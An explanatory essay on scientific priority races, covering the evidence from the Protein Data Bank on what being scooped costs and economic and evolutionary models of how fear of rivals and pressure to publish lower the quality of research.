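# Speed and quality when scientists fear being scooped

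## What is a priority race, and what does the loser lose?

Scientists get credit for a discovery mainly by publishing it first. Sociologists call this credit "priority", and the priority rule is the convention that most or all of it goes to whoever publishes first. In a priority race, two or more teams work towards the same result at the same time, each hoping to publish first. The winner scoops the others, who find their result, or a very similar one, already public under someone else's name. Having a rival gives scientists a reason to hurry, and they have long worried that hurrying makes their work worse. That worry now extends to mathematicians racing with the help of AI and to companies that rush AI models to market.

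Robert Merton, an American sociologist, gave the classic account of the priority rule in 1957. Once a scientist publishes a finding, anyone may use it, and the scientist can neither charge for it nor take it back. The scientist keeps only "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it (quoted in Hong and Walsh, 2008, *For Money or Glory?*). Recognition brings jobs, grants and prizes. The rule therefore rewards scientists for making their findings public, but Merton also called the culture of science "pathogenic", because it prizes original discoveries so highly when they are so hard to make.

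Fights over priority can be ugly. In the 1980s the American virologist Robert Gallo and the French virologist Luc Montagnier quarrelled in public over which of them had discovered HIV. Their governments had to broker a peace, as the economists Hill and Stein recount in *Race to the Bottom* (2025).

How hard scientists race should depend on the priority premium, which is how much more credit the first team gets than the second. Two teams have little reason to hurry if they will split the credit evenly, but good reason if the winner takes it all. Economists who model research races have mostly assumed that the winner takes it all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a reason that Partha Dasgupta and Paul David proposed in 1994. Once the first paper is out, the second team cannot prove that it would have reached the result without reading that paper,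 so even a community that wanted to share the credit might find it hard.

Quality here means how well a team carried out the work, not how important the subject is. A blurred picture of a protein that causes disease, for example, is poor work on an important subject. Citation counts reflect both quality and importance, which is a serious problem for anyone studying races, since the subjects that attract rivals tend to be the important ones. Hill and Stein insist on measuring only how well the work was done.

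Fear of a rival (race pressure) is also different from the need to publish a lot (volume pressure). A biologist whose university counts papers has a reason to finish quickly even if nobody else is working on the same protein. A mathematician with a permanent post, no quota and one fast competitor also has a reason to finish quickly, but only until the competitor gives up. The phrase "publish or perish" covers both cases, so people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Critics blame competition not only for haste but also for secrecy, the sabotage of rivals and, in rare cases, fabricated data.

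### How common it is, and how common the fear is

Being scooped is a normal part of a scientific career. In a survey of American scientists reported in *Competition in Science* (Hagstrom 1974), more than 60 percent said that another scientist had published a discovery of theirs first at least once. About a third were concerned that it would happen to their current work. Productive scientists whose papers were often cited were the most likely to have been scooped. Worry was most common among young scientists and those who had been scooped before.

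The fear seems to have grown since then, at least in biology. Hong and Walsh compared Hagstrom's 1966 answers with a 1998 survey that asked the same question in three of the same fields. The share of scientists who were at least slightly concerned that someone would beat them rose from 64 to 74 percent. (Hagstrom's "about a third" counts only people with moderate or strong concern.) Nearly all of the rise came from experimental biologists, whose share rose from 63 to 81 percent. The share rose from 60 to 68 percent among mathematicians and hardly changed among physicists. The exact size of the change is unreliable, because only 176 people answered the question in 1998 and that survey sampled members of professional societies, while Hagstrom sampled university departments.

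The same scientists had also become more guarded. By 1998 only 13 percent of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current research with everyone who did similar work, and concern about being beaten was the strongest predictor of secrecy that Hong and Walsh found. So biologists often can't find out whether they have a rival.

### Finding races in the Protein Data Bank

None of these surveys measures how much scientists lose by being scooped. Measuring that requires pairs of teams that were pursuing the same result, and such pairs are hard to find. Two papers on minimum wages, for example, may use different methods in different places, so the first does not really scoop the second. Teams that lose also often abandon the project, which leaves no paper to count.

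Hill and Stein avoided both problems by looking at structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Each project asks a narrow question with one right answer, and most teams use the same method, x-ray crystallography. They grow the protein into crystals, fire x-rays at them and work out a model of the protein from the pattern of scattered rays. Before a journal will publish the result, the team must upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that held more than 150,000 structures at the time of the study.

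The archive records two dates that researchers can use to identify races. The deposit date is the day the team uploads the structure, usually close to the day it submits its paper. The release date is the day the structure becomes public, typically two to six months later, at about the time the paper appears. Between the two dates, rivals cannot see the structure or learn that someone has deposited it. If no paper has appeared after a year, the archive releases the structure anyway, so abandoned projects stay in the data.

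Hill and Stein counted a race wherever two teams had independently deposited structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before either structure came out. The team whose structure came out first won. They left out near-ties, in which the structures came out less than two weeks apart. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the archive, or just under 5 percent.

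One of these races was to determine the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its x-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team deposited its structure first, on March 27, 2013. The Leiden team deposited its own a week later, unaware of the competition. Irvine's structure came out in June, with a paper in *Science*. Leiden's came out in August, and its paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden team learned of the Irvine paper while its own was under review, and noted in it that Irvine's arrangement of the two proteins was "essentially identical with ours". Over the next five years, the Irvine paper collected 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

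Comparing winners with losers shows the effect of losing only if better teams do not systematically win. Winners did come somewhat more often from North America, Europe and the world's top 50 universities, and their records alone predicted about 6 percent more citations. But the two sides deposited structures of nearly equal quality, and the estimated effect of losing barely changed when Hill and Stein adjusted for differences between the teams. Luck with crystals, staff and slow reviewers seems to decide most of these races.

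### What second place costs

Losers fared worse than winners, but far better than they would in a winner-take-all model. Of the winning projects, 88 percent ended in a published paper, and the share was 2.6 percentage points lower for losing projects. Winners placed 32 percent of their projects in one of the field's ten leading journals, and losers' share was 6 points, or about a fifth, lower. The average winner received 29 citations in five years, and the average loser 21 percent fewer. Winners had a 15 percent chance of producing a paper among the most-cited tenth of its year, compared with about 11 percent for losers. The loser received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations.

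Most of the citation gap comes from editors' decisions about where the papers appear. Where both papers reached a ranked journal, the loser's citations were 16 percent lower, but the gap shrank to 4 percent when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Readers give little weight to who was first when the two papers appear in equally prominent places. Leading journals seem to take a scooped paper only when it is too late to refuse. Of the scooped papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out, and the editors had already accepted most of them. One publisher agreed to share its review dates only anonymously, because it did not want public evidence that it prints scooped papers.

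The loser's share of citations varies with the length of the delay and the teams' reputations. Losers whose work came out within a month of the winner's had no fewer citations than the winner, while those who came out eight months later had about half as many. Some of those late teams chose to delay, so time alone may not explain the gap. The winner received about 55 percent of the two teams' citations when they had similar standing, 65 percent when a well-known team beat an obscure one, and only 46 percent when an obscure team beat a well-known one.

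Losing also harms careers. Over the following five years, scientists on losing teams were about 6 percent less likely than those on winning teams to publish another structure, and 2 percent less likely to publish anything in the life sciences. Those who stayed wrote about as many papers as before, but the losers' later work, excluding the contested paper, received 20 percent fewer citations. The difference was 34 percent for novices, whose first paper was at most seven years old, and 16 percent for veterans. After ten years the effects were smaller and too imprecise to rely on.

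All these figures describe teams that had finished the work before they lost. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their x-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams spent 1.4 years longer on the project than teams that lost after depositing. They added further structures, wrote more about what the protein does and less about its shape, and often used the winner's structure as a template for their own. Their citation gap was still wider, at 28 percent. Teams that gave up at this stage and deposited nothing do not appear in the archive, so these figures probably understate the harm of losing early.

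### What scientists expect to lose

In September 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. The biologists estimated how likely a rival was to scoop them before publication, and what would happen to their own paper if a rival did so in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the archive's record. Its middle column covers the races most like the imagined one, in which the loser was beaten early and at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

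| | PDB, full sample | PDB, closest match | Scientists' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival scoops a finished project | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped project still gets published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Drop in journal rank (standard deviations of impact factor) | 0.19 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Citations lost, relative to the winner | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |
| Split of citations, winner to loser | 56–44 | 54–46 | 71–29 |

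The scientists were too pessimistic on every measure, and their errors compound when the chance of losing is multiplied by the share of citations lost. By this calculation, the average respondent expected a finished project to lose about 16 percent of its citations to rivals. The same calculation gives about 1 percent for the closest match and 0.6 percent for the full sample. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025).

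There are reasons to discount the survey a little. Only 822 of 8,984 scientists replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to do so. Respondents may also have defined scooping more loosely than as a near-identical protein in the archive. A looser definition could explain some of the 27 percent, but it cannot explain the 59 percent, because for that question respondents were told that they had already lost.

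A 3 percent risk per project is consistent with Hagstrom's finding that most scientists lose a race sooner or later. Over 30 independent projects, a scientist facing that risk has a 60 percent chance of losing at least once.

Scientists' estimates of what they would lose by being scooped matter more to how much they rush than the losses recorded in the archive. A team decides when to publish before it knows who will win the race, and often before it knows whether it has a rival. When it considers spending three more months on checks, it can only guess how likely it is to be scooped and how much it would lose. A team that expects a 71–29 split of the citations will hurry accordingly, whatever share it would in fact have received. Scientists are slow to correct these guesses through experience, since most see too few projects scooped at a late stage to learn the average loss, and Hagstrom's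 respondents worried more once they had been scooped.

The fear is partly justified, though, because a novice who is scooped stands to lose a third of the citations to their later work. The 3 percent figure also covers only the months after deposit, when the work is done and it is too late to take more care. Among the projects with usable dates, Hill and Stein counted 1,778 defeats before deposit and 979 after it, so the risk to a team still deciding how long to spend is well above 3 percent. Even the 3 percent figure is low partly because scientists already hurry, and those who took another year over each project would face a higher risk.

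## Why would a careful scientist rush?

Another month of work usually makes a paper better, but it also gives a rival another month to publish first. In *Researcher's Dilemma*, the economists Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) studied how researchers should make this trade-off, using Charles Darwin as an example. In 1856, Darwin came across a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace on how new species arise. Darwin wanted to publish a complete account of natural selection, but he worried that he ought to get a short summary out quickly. He held out until 1858, when a second parcel from Wallace convinced him he was about to lose priority. He then settled for a sketch of about a dozen pages, and the Linnean Society heard both men's papers on July 1.

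Darwin was a careful scientist, and so are the scientists in economists' models of races to publish first. These modeled scientists know exactly how much better their work would be if they took longer, but they still publish early.

### Two scientists and one project

Hill and Stein model two equally able scientists who have the same idea and work on it in secret. Each wants as much credit as possible.

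A scientist first chooses how much to invest in getting the project started. A larger investment gives her a better chance of success, g, though each extra dollar helps less than the last, and if she fails, she gets nothing. In structural biology, the investment is mostly the time and money a team spends trying to grow a crystal.

If she succeeds, she decides how long to work before publishing, called the maturation time, m. Quality, Q(m), rises with m, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling of 1. The project's potential, P, is the attention it would earn if she did it perfectly. The finished work is worth P × Q(m), so work with a quality of 0.7 is worth 70 percent of the project's potential.

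In Hill and Stein's model, the first team to publish receives a share *a* of the credit, and the second receives a smaller share *b*, which is more than zero. Credit loses value over time at a yearly rate *r*, so coming first is worth a × e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) and coming second is worth b × e^(−rm) × P × Q(m).

The scientist doesn't know whether or when her rival started. She thinks any start time from Δ years before hers to Δ years after is equally likely. So she can't tell whether she is ahead or behind, and her best plan is the same whatever day she starts.

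Without a rival, a scientist should publish when Q′/Q, the rate at which the work is improving relative to its present quality, equals r. If r is 10 percent a year, she should keep working as long as another year would improve the work by more than 10 percent.

A rival adds a second cost of delay, because her expected share of the credit shrinks as she waits. Call that expected share C(m). She now wants to make e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × C(m) as large as possible. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

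Q′/Q = r + h, where h = −C′/C.

So h is the rate at which delay eats into her expected credit. To find it, suppose that both scientists plan to work for the same time, so that each wins half of the races between them. A further year's delay then raises her chance of losing by g/(2Δ), and losing costs her a − b. Dividing the product of these by her expected share gives the formula that Hill and Stein derive:

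h = g(a − b) / (Δ × [2a − g(a − b)]).

The added risk rises with the priority premium, a − b. It is also larger when a rival is likely and when rivals tend to start at about the same time.

Hill and Stein's first proposition follows directly. When a rival becomes more likely, h rises, and scientists publish sooner and do worse work.

The potential P doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies the payoff from every possible publication date. A project's importance therefore gives a scientist no reason in itself to hurry or to take more care. It affects that choice only by attracting rivals. Hill and Stein's second proposition is that scientists invest more in starting projects of high potential, which makes races over them more likely. To see why, suppose they invested no more in an important project than in a minor one. They would face no more competition on the important project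 and could do it at least as well, so it would be worth more to them. They would then want to invest more in it, contrary to the assumption.

The third proposition in Hill and Stein's model combines these two results. It predicts that scientists rush the most important projects most and therefore do them worst. They later tested this prediction on protein structures.

### What the rush costs in an example

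How much quality a race sacrifices depends on how quickly the work improves. Suppose quality is Q = 1 − e^(−m), where m is the time spent on the work in years. Quality is then 0.63 after one year, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three. This formula is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated it from real projects. The example also assumes that r is 0.1 a year, that there is certain to be a rival, and that the two start within one year of each other.

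With these values, h equals the gap between the two shares of the credit. If the split is 70–30, for instance, a month's delay raises the chance of losing by about 4 percentage points, and the loser gets 40 points less credit than the winner. The scientist therefore loses about 1.7 of the 50 points she can expect on average, or 3.3 percent, by taking the extra month. That is 40 percent a year, so h is 0.4. The scientist should work for ln(1 + 1/(r + h)) years, and the resulting quality is 1/(1 + r + h).

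| Split of credit, winner to loser | Added risk (h) | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 2.4 years | 0.91 |
| 55–45 | 0.1 | 1.8 years | 0.83 |
| 70–30 | 0.4 | 1.1 years | 0.67 |
| 100–0 | 1 | 0.65 years | 0.48 |

The two middle rows are close to the 56–44 split that Hill and Stein measured in the archive and the 71–29 split that scientists expected. In this example, the scientists' exaggerated fear shortens the work by about eight months and lowers its quality from 0.83 to 0.67.

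The direction of these effects doesn't depend on the quality formula, but their size does. If the work matured twice as fast, a 70–30 race would lower quality from 0.95 to 0.80, much less than the fall from 0.91 to 0.67 in the table. Being certain to face a rival is also an extreme case. If the chance of a rival is only 50 percent and the split is still 70–30, the scientist works for 1.6 years and reaches a quality of 0.79. In practice, the third proposition means that a minor protein that might attract a rival gets 1.6 years of work, while an important one that is sure to attract a rival gets 1.1.

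The formula fails when rivals start almost together. Suppose their start times lie within four months of each other and the split is 70–30. According to the formula, both should publish after about seven months, at a quality of 0.43. But either of them would then do better to give up on first place, work for the full 2.4 years and take the loser's 30 percent. If one did, the other could slow down too, and the first would be tempted to race again, so no fixed plan suits them both. Hill and Stein exclude such cases by assuming that Δ is large enough.

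If society is no more impatient than the scientists are, a planner who cared about the knowledge and not about who found it would have both scientists take the full 2.4 years, so the hurry is a loss. If the project concerned an urgent disease and society discounted the future at 50 percent a year, the ideal time would be 1.1 years, which is what the 70–30 race would produce.

### From patent races to priority races

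Hill and Stein's model resembles the models of patent races that Glenn Loury, Jennifer Reinganum and other economists built around 1980. In those models, several firms try to invent the same thing, and when one succeeds is random. A firm can improve its chances by spending more, but what it spent last year doesn't help it this year. No firm can get visibly ahead, so none has a reason to ease off or give up. Economists used these models to study how much firms spend, but the race ends as soon as someone makes the invention, so no firm has to decide how long to keep improving it.

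In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff and colleagues model how long a researcher develops an idea before making it public. Ideas come to researchers at random, and the winner takes all the credit. If a rival has ideas at a constant rate of λ a year, the condition for publishing is Q′/Q = r + λ, which is Hill and Stein's condition with λ in place of h. With one rival who has the idea once every two years on average, the quality formula used above implies that the researcher works for about a year and reaches a quality of 0.63. With three such rivals, she works for just under six months and reaches 0.38. Hill and Stein added the choice of whether to enter. *Researcher's Dilemma* has no such choice, so important ideas don't attract more competition.

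*Researcher's Dilemma* also covers races between unequal researchers. The one who has ideas more frequently spends longer on each, because a rival who has them less frequently is less of a threat. If the first researcher starts having ideas even more frequently, the rival hurries more. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest that American mathematicians came under this pressure after 1992, when many Soviet mathematicians arrived. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran had found that the Americans whose work overlapped most with the newcomers' published less, and that their papers earned fewer citations. This is weak evidence of rushing, since the newcomers may just have taken the best problems.

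Steep rewards for being first make scientists rush. People often blame steep rewards in general, such as the weight that universities give to papers in a few leading journals. But Bobtcheff and colleagues show that a steeper reward for getting into a leading journal makes researchers wait longer, provided that better-developed papers are more likely to get in. A larger reward for second place also makes them wait longer. When the prize goes to the best entry, as in the contests that other economists have modelled, competition is a reason to do better work. Leading journals reward both speed and quality, since they want excellent papers but rarely take scooped ones, so we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is stronger.

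Rival firms may patent too early or too late, depending on the circumstances, according to Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (2016). The paper also cites a survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, which found evidence that firms outside patent races delay disclosure. This supports the claim that rivals speed up disclosure, but it doesn't show how rivalry affects quality.

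### When quality depends on luck

In Hill and Stein's model, a given amount of work always produces the same quality. Real laboratories are less predictable, and crystallographers attribute a good crystal to trial and error or "dumb luck". But a scientist can usually try again, so more time allows more attempts and can still improve quality. If a single stroke of luck permanently fixed a project's quality, waiting would not improve it and a race would do no harm.

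Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023), in *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning*, model a race between two researchers who each run one experiment per round. An experiment can fail, produce a routine result, or produce a breakthrough, and at the start neither researcher knows whether a breakthrough is possible. After each round, either can publish their best result so far, which ends the race and leaves the other with nothing. Every routine result makes them more doubtful that a breakthrough is possible, and eventually they settle for publishing a routine result.

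Two rivals settle for a result sooner than two partners would, so competition shortens the work here too, but the damage is different. These researchers publish a minor result when they might have found a major one. The result is still sound, because they don't make mistakes or skip checks. In the terms used for proteins, competition lowers the importance of their work but not its quality.

### Rivals who can see each other

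In *Researcher's Dilemma*, secrecy protects careful work. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that if two researchers have just had the same idea and both know it, each wants to publish a moment before the other, and the time spent on improvement falls to zero. Darwin's behaviour fits this fairly well. He carried on with his full account while Wallace was only a possible rival, and gave it up once he knew that Wallace had the same idea.

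Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues found that openness can also make researchers less likely to rush. Suppose a breakthrough is worth eight times as much as a routine result, and there is a 60 percent chance that one is possible. Half of all experiments fail. If a breakthrough is possible, 30 percent of the successful experiments produce it. There are two rounds, and results lose a tenth of their value between them. Under the conditions the researchers derive, a scientist working in secret publishes a routine result at once, for fear that her rival has one too. If the two can see each other's results, she publishes at once only when her rival also has something to publish. Otherwise, she can safely run another experiment.

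Whether openness helps therefore depends on what it reveals. In *Researcher's Dilemma* it can only reveal a threat, while in the model by Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues it can also reveal that there is no threat yet. They conclude that openness lengthens the search when breakthroughs are uncertain and rare and experiments often fail, which they believe is true of much of science. Secrecy can lengthen the search when experiments usually work and a breakthrough is probably possible. Hill and Stein's model includes neither effect, because its scientists learn nothing about each other until one of them publishes. A team that could see it was two years ahead would presumably have little reason to hurry.

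### Punishing errors later

In these models, poor work earns less credit but brings no later penalty. Bobtcheff and colleagues come closest to adding one, in a version of their model where rough papers spend longer with referees. Researchers then have a reason to polish a paper before submitting it, and impatient researchers polish more than patient ones because they mind the delay more. A young scientist seeking tenure would therefore take more care than a tenured professor. In Hill and Stein's model, by contrast, impatient researchers always spend less time on the work. Better refereeing can also backfire, because researchers may leave more of the repairs to referees who are good at fixing weak papers.

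The worked example can also include a penalty for errors found after publication. Let Q be the probability that the result is right, and suppose that a scientist loses all her credit if someone finds it to be wrong. The figures in the table then apply if every error is found. In the 70–30 race, the scientist works for 1.1 years and is right two times out of three. If only half of all errors are found, she works for five months and is right one time in three. At that same detection rate, a scientist in the winner-take-all race publishes at once with a result that is sure to be wrong, because the error has an even chance of going unnoticed.

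Harsher penalties for errors make scientists more careful. If every error is discovered and the disgrace is a further loss equal to the value of the credit, the scientist in the 70–30 race works for 1.8 years and is right five times out of six. She would be equally careful in a 55–45 race without the extra penalty. Punishing errors can therefore offset a large priority premium, but only if the errors are found soon. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a penalty that arrives after ten years counts for little more than a third as much as an immediate one.

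Competition may even discourage some fraud. Felgenhauer, in *Competition for publication-based rewards*, models researchers who can get a publishable result through honest experiments or manipulation, both of which take effort. More competitors reduce each researcher's expected reward, so manipulation may no longer be worth the effort. This argument depends on fraud taking effort, so it is less reassuring about haste, which saves effort.

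## Can hasty methods spread without anyone choosing them?

In the models described so far, scientists hurry because they have calculated that it benefits them. Few real scientists make such calculations. They mostly learn how to work from supervisors and colleagues, and most of them want to get things right. Hasty methods could still spread among them. If laboratories that take less care publish more, they will place more of their students in good jobs, and those students will take the laboratories' habits with them.

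Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, compare the spread of hasty methods to the evolution of the giraffe's neck. Necks grew longer because giraffes that happened to have longer ones got more food and left more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched them. Research methods can evolve in the same way, because they vary between laboratories, affect careers and pass from teachers to students.

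### Why careful laboratories lose ground

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. In each round, a laboratory may test a new hypothesis, and one in ten of these hypotheses is true. A laboratory's power, W, is the chance that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for the rigour of its methods. More effort lowers the false-positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, but it also slows the laboratory down:

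false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

chance of starting a study in a given round = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

In the model, journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. The table applies these rules to laboratories with the same power (0.8) but different levels of effort.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | True findings | False findings | Share of papers that are false |
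|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 8 | 60 | 88% |

After each round, one of the older laboratories closes and a new one opens. To find a parent for the new laboratory, the program draws ten laboratories at random and picks the one with the most credit. The new laboratory copies its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes. All the laboratories start with an effort of 75, but one that happens to inherit an effort of 74 publishes slightly more and is slightly more likely to become a parent. Over a million rounds, effort falls towards its minimum and most published findings are false, even though no laboratory ever decides to take less care.

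The careless laboratory in the table also makes more true discoveries than the careful one, 8 against 5 in 100 rounds. It runs more studies, and Smaldino and McElreath assume that its carelessness doesn't make it miss anything. But readers can't tell its 8 true findings from its 60 false ones.

Laboratories in this model cannot scoop one another. They get ahead by publishing often, so the decline comes from pressure to publish more rather than pressure to publish first.

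Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline by having laboratories repeat published studies. If a repeat failed to confirm a finding, the laboratory that published it lost 100 times the credit it had earned for it. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly when half of all studies were repeats. In a simpler version of the model, frequent repeats could make careful laboratories better off on average. But a few careless laboratories always escaped detection, and these had the highest scores. Since the highest-scoring of ten laboratories becomes the parent, the luckiest laboratories have more influence than the average ones.

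The simulation's set-up also weakens the penalty. One laboratory closes each round, so a laboratory lasts about 100 rounds on average, while the literature grows to a million results. A laboratory that picks a study at random to repeat will therefore usually pick one from a laboratory that has already closed and can no longer be penalized. Late penalties also did little to deter the rational scientists in the earlier models.

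In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and reproduced its main result, the collapse in effort. They also found a coding error in the runs where laboratories could evolve to do more or fewer repeats. With the error fixed, laboratories at first switched almost entirely to repeating old studies, because the model's journals accept every repeat whatever the result. Once effort had fallen far enough, new positive results became so easy to get that laboratories went back to pursuing them.

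### How a small sample makes a positive finding less likely to be true

In many fields, the easiest way to save time is to study fewer people. Suppose a treatment raises people's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. A study with about 400 people in the treated group and 400 in the comparison group has an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. With 80 people in each group, the chance is 24 percent. Studies this weak are common. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, and the average chance of detecting an effect of this size was 24 percent.

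Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work. Large studies detect 80 of the 100, and 45 of the 900 useless treatments also pass the 5 percent threshold by chance, so 80 of the 125 positive findings are true, or 64 percent. Small studies detect only 24 of the treatments that work, while 45 useless ones still pass, so 24 of the 69 positive findings are true, or 35 percent. The percentage falls because small studies miss more of the treatments that work, while each useless treatment is as likely to pass as before.

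Small studies are still better for a scientist's career. Someone who can recruit 800 people can run one large study or five small ones. The large study has a 12.5 percent chance of a positive result, while the five small ones produce 0.35 positive results on average, nearly three times as many.

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, used values from the scientific literature to calculate what sample size would best serve a scientist's career. In their model, the best choice was small samples that gave studies a power of 10 to 40 percent, and about half of the published studies reached the wrong conclusion. The modeled scientist chooses small samples deliberately, so weak studies alone can't show whether real scientists did the same or copied successful colleagues.

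### What happens when a rival can publish first

Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, used an evolutionary model to study the priority rule. Their simulated scientists differ in how large a sample they collect before publishing. A larger sample gives a study more power but takes longer to collect, and in the meantime a rival may publish on the same question and take most of the credit. Each new generation tends to copy the sample sizes of the previous generation's most successful scientists.

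When the first to publish earned more than the second, samples shrank from generation to generation. Statistical power fell, a smaller share of published findings was true, and the average study carried less information. These effects grew with the premium for publishing first and with the intensity of competition. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists knowingly cut their work short when the premium is large, whereas here samples shrink because scientists who would wait longer have fewer imitators.

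Tiokhin and colleagues then tested several reforms. One was scoop protection, in which a journal will publish a finding even if another team has just published the same one. The journal *eLife* and the PLOS journals had already adopted it. The policy raises the reward for coming second, so a scientist loses less by collecting more data, and in the simulation it led to larger samples. Crystallographers already have some protection of this kind, since the losers of protein races receive 44 percent of the two papers' citations.

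Tiokhin told Biocompare that scoop protection is "no panacea" (*Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*). One reason is that even without a rival, the scientist with 800 recruits publishes more by running five small studies.

Longer set-up times also led to larger samples. Many journals and funders want scientists to preregister their studies, which means filing a plan before collecting any data. Some journals also review the plan, an arrangement known as a registered report. Both add time to every study, however small. Suppose that setting up a study took as long as recruiting 800 people. In the time needed for one large study, the scientist could then run only 1.7 small ones instead of five, and she would publish about 8 percent fewer positive results than if she ran the large one. Tiokhin and colleagues are wary of faster journals for the same reason. A long wait for a decision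 also adds time to every paper, and removing it helps the scientists who write the most papers.

However, start-up costs do not slow a rival, so a small study still finishes as many weeks ahead of a large one as before. Start-up costs reduce the reward for volume, while scoop protection reduces the reward for being first.

In the simulation, large rewards for negative results made samples smaller, the opposite of the effect reformers hope for. Many reformers want journals to publish more negative results so that scientists have less reason to hunt for positive ones. When only positive results count, the scientist with 800 recruits earns nearly three times as much from five small studies as from one large one. If negative results count equally, every study earns the same, so the five small studies earn her five times as much. Many of her negative results will also be wrong, because small studies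 miss most of the treatments that work.

### Publishing too early without rivals or imitation

The philosopher Remco Heesen reached a similar conclusion with a single rational scientist who has no competitor. In Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, the scientist decides how sure to be of a result before publishing it. Call this level of confidence p. The surer she wants to be, the fewer studies she can finish in a year, λ(p), and no amount of time makes her certain. Reviewers accept a correct paper with probability β and a mistaken one with probability α. A published correct paper earns her credit of c₁, and a published mistaken one earns c₂. Her credit per year is

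C(p) = λ(p) × [c₁βp + c₂α(1 − p)].

The value of her work to society has the same form, except that a published mistake is worth v₂ to society instead of c₂. Heesen assumes that v₂ is lower than c₂, because a published mistake misleads other researchers and perhaps doctors, while its author may keep collecting citations for it even after others refute it. Given these assumptions, the scientist never aims for more certainty than society would want, and except in special cases she aims for less.

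Heesen's illustrative speed function, λ(p) = 1 − p², shows how far the scientist's best choice can differ from society's. Suppose that reviewers accept all correct papers and half of the mistaken ones, and that a published mistake earns half as much credit as a correct paper but does as much harm to society as a correct paper does good. The scientist then does best to publish when she is 48 percent sure of her result, while society benefits most if she waits until she is 70 percent sure. By publishing at the lower level, she finishes about 50 percent more studies.

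Even in this example, society doesn't want her to be 99 percent sure, because she would then publish hardly anything. Denying credit for refuted papers wouldn't be enough either. She would then wait until she was 58 percent sure, still short of 70 percent, because she would lose nothing when a mistake did harm. The gap would close if reviewers caught every mistake, but Heesen thinks that is too much to ask. Stricter reviewers would also reject more correct papers. A cap on the number of papers a scientist may publish could help, but the cap would have to differ for each kind of work.

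Heesen's scientist rushes because she wants as much credit as possible per year, so scoop protection would not stop her from rushing. He expects selection to make the problem worse, since scientists who rush are more likely to succeed.

### How much depends on the assumptions

These modellers chose most of the rewards in their models, and some of the results follow almost directly from those choices. One reviewer found the main results of Tiokhin and colleagues "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model", as Tiokhin recounts in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*. If large samples take longer and whoever is late loses credit, we should expect samples to shrink. The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, and it produced the surprising result about negative findings, but it can't show how large the effect is in any real field. In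 a laboratory game with human players, competition for novelty did lead people to gather less information, as Tiokhin reports in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*.

The result about negative findings depends particularly on the assumption that a negative result from a tiny study is rewarded as much as one from a large study, but journals needn't treat them alike. When Higginson and Munafò modelled journals that favoured larger samples, scientists ran stronger studies and more of the published findings were correct, although very strict journals left almost no one exploring new ideas. In *The world of research has gone berserk* (2018), Campbell and Gustafson modelled journals that required an adequate sample size. Published findings became more reliable, especially where journals valued novelty highly, but many more true findings went unpublished.

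Smaldino and McElreath's bleak result depends on the assumption that care never helps a laboratory to publish. All their laboratories draw hypotheses from the same pool, so extra effort only reduces the number of positive results. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let effort also improve the choice of hypothesis, for instance through better theory or wider reading. In their simulations, care collapsed whether all hypotheses had a 1 percent chance of being true or all had a 25 percent chance. But when laboratories could raise the chance from 1 percent towards 25 percent by taking more care, careful work spread and lasted. Laboratories that took less care tested worse ideas, got more negative results and published less.

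Careless science remained a stable outcome in Stewart and Plotkin's model too. A field that starts out careless enough will stay that way, even though a careful field can stay careful under the same pressure to publish. The effort needed for checking also matters. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that earlier accounts treated people's limited time for checking as fixed, and that AI could greatly reduce the effort involved.

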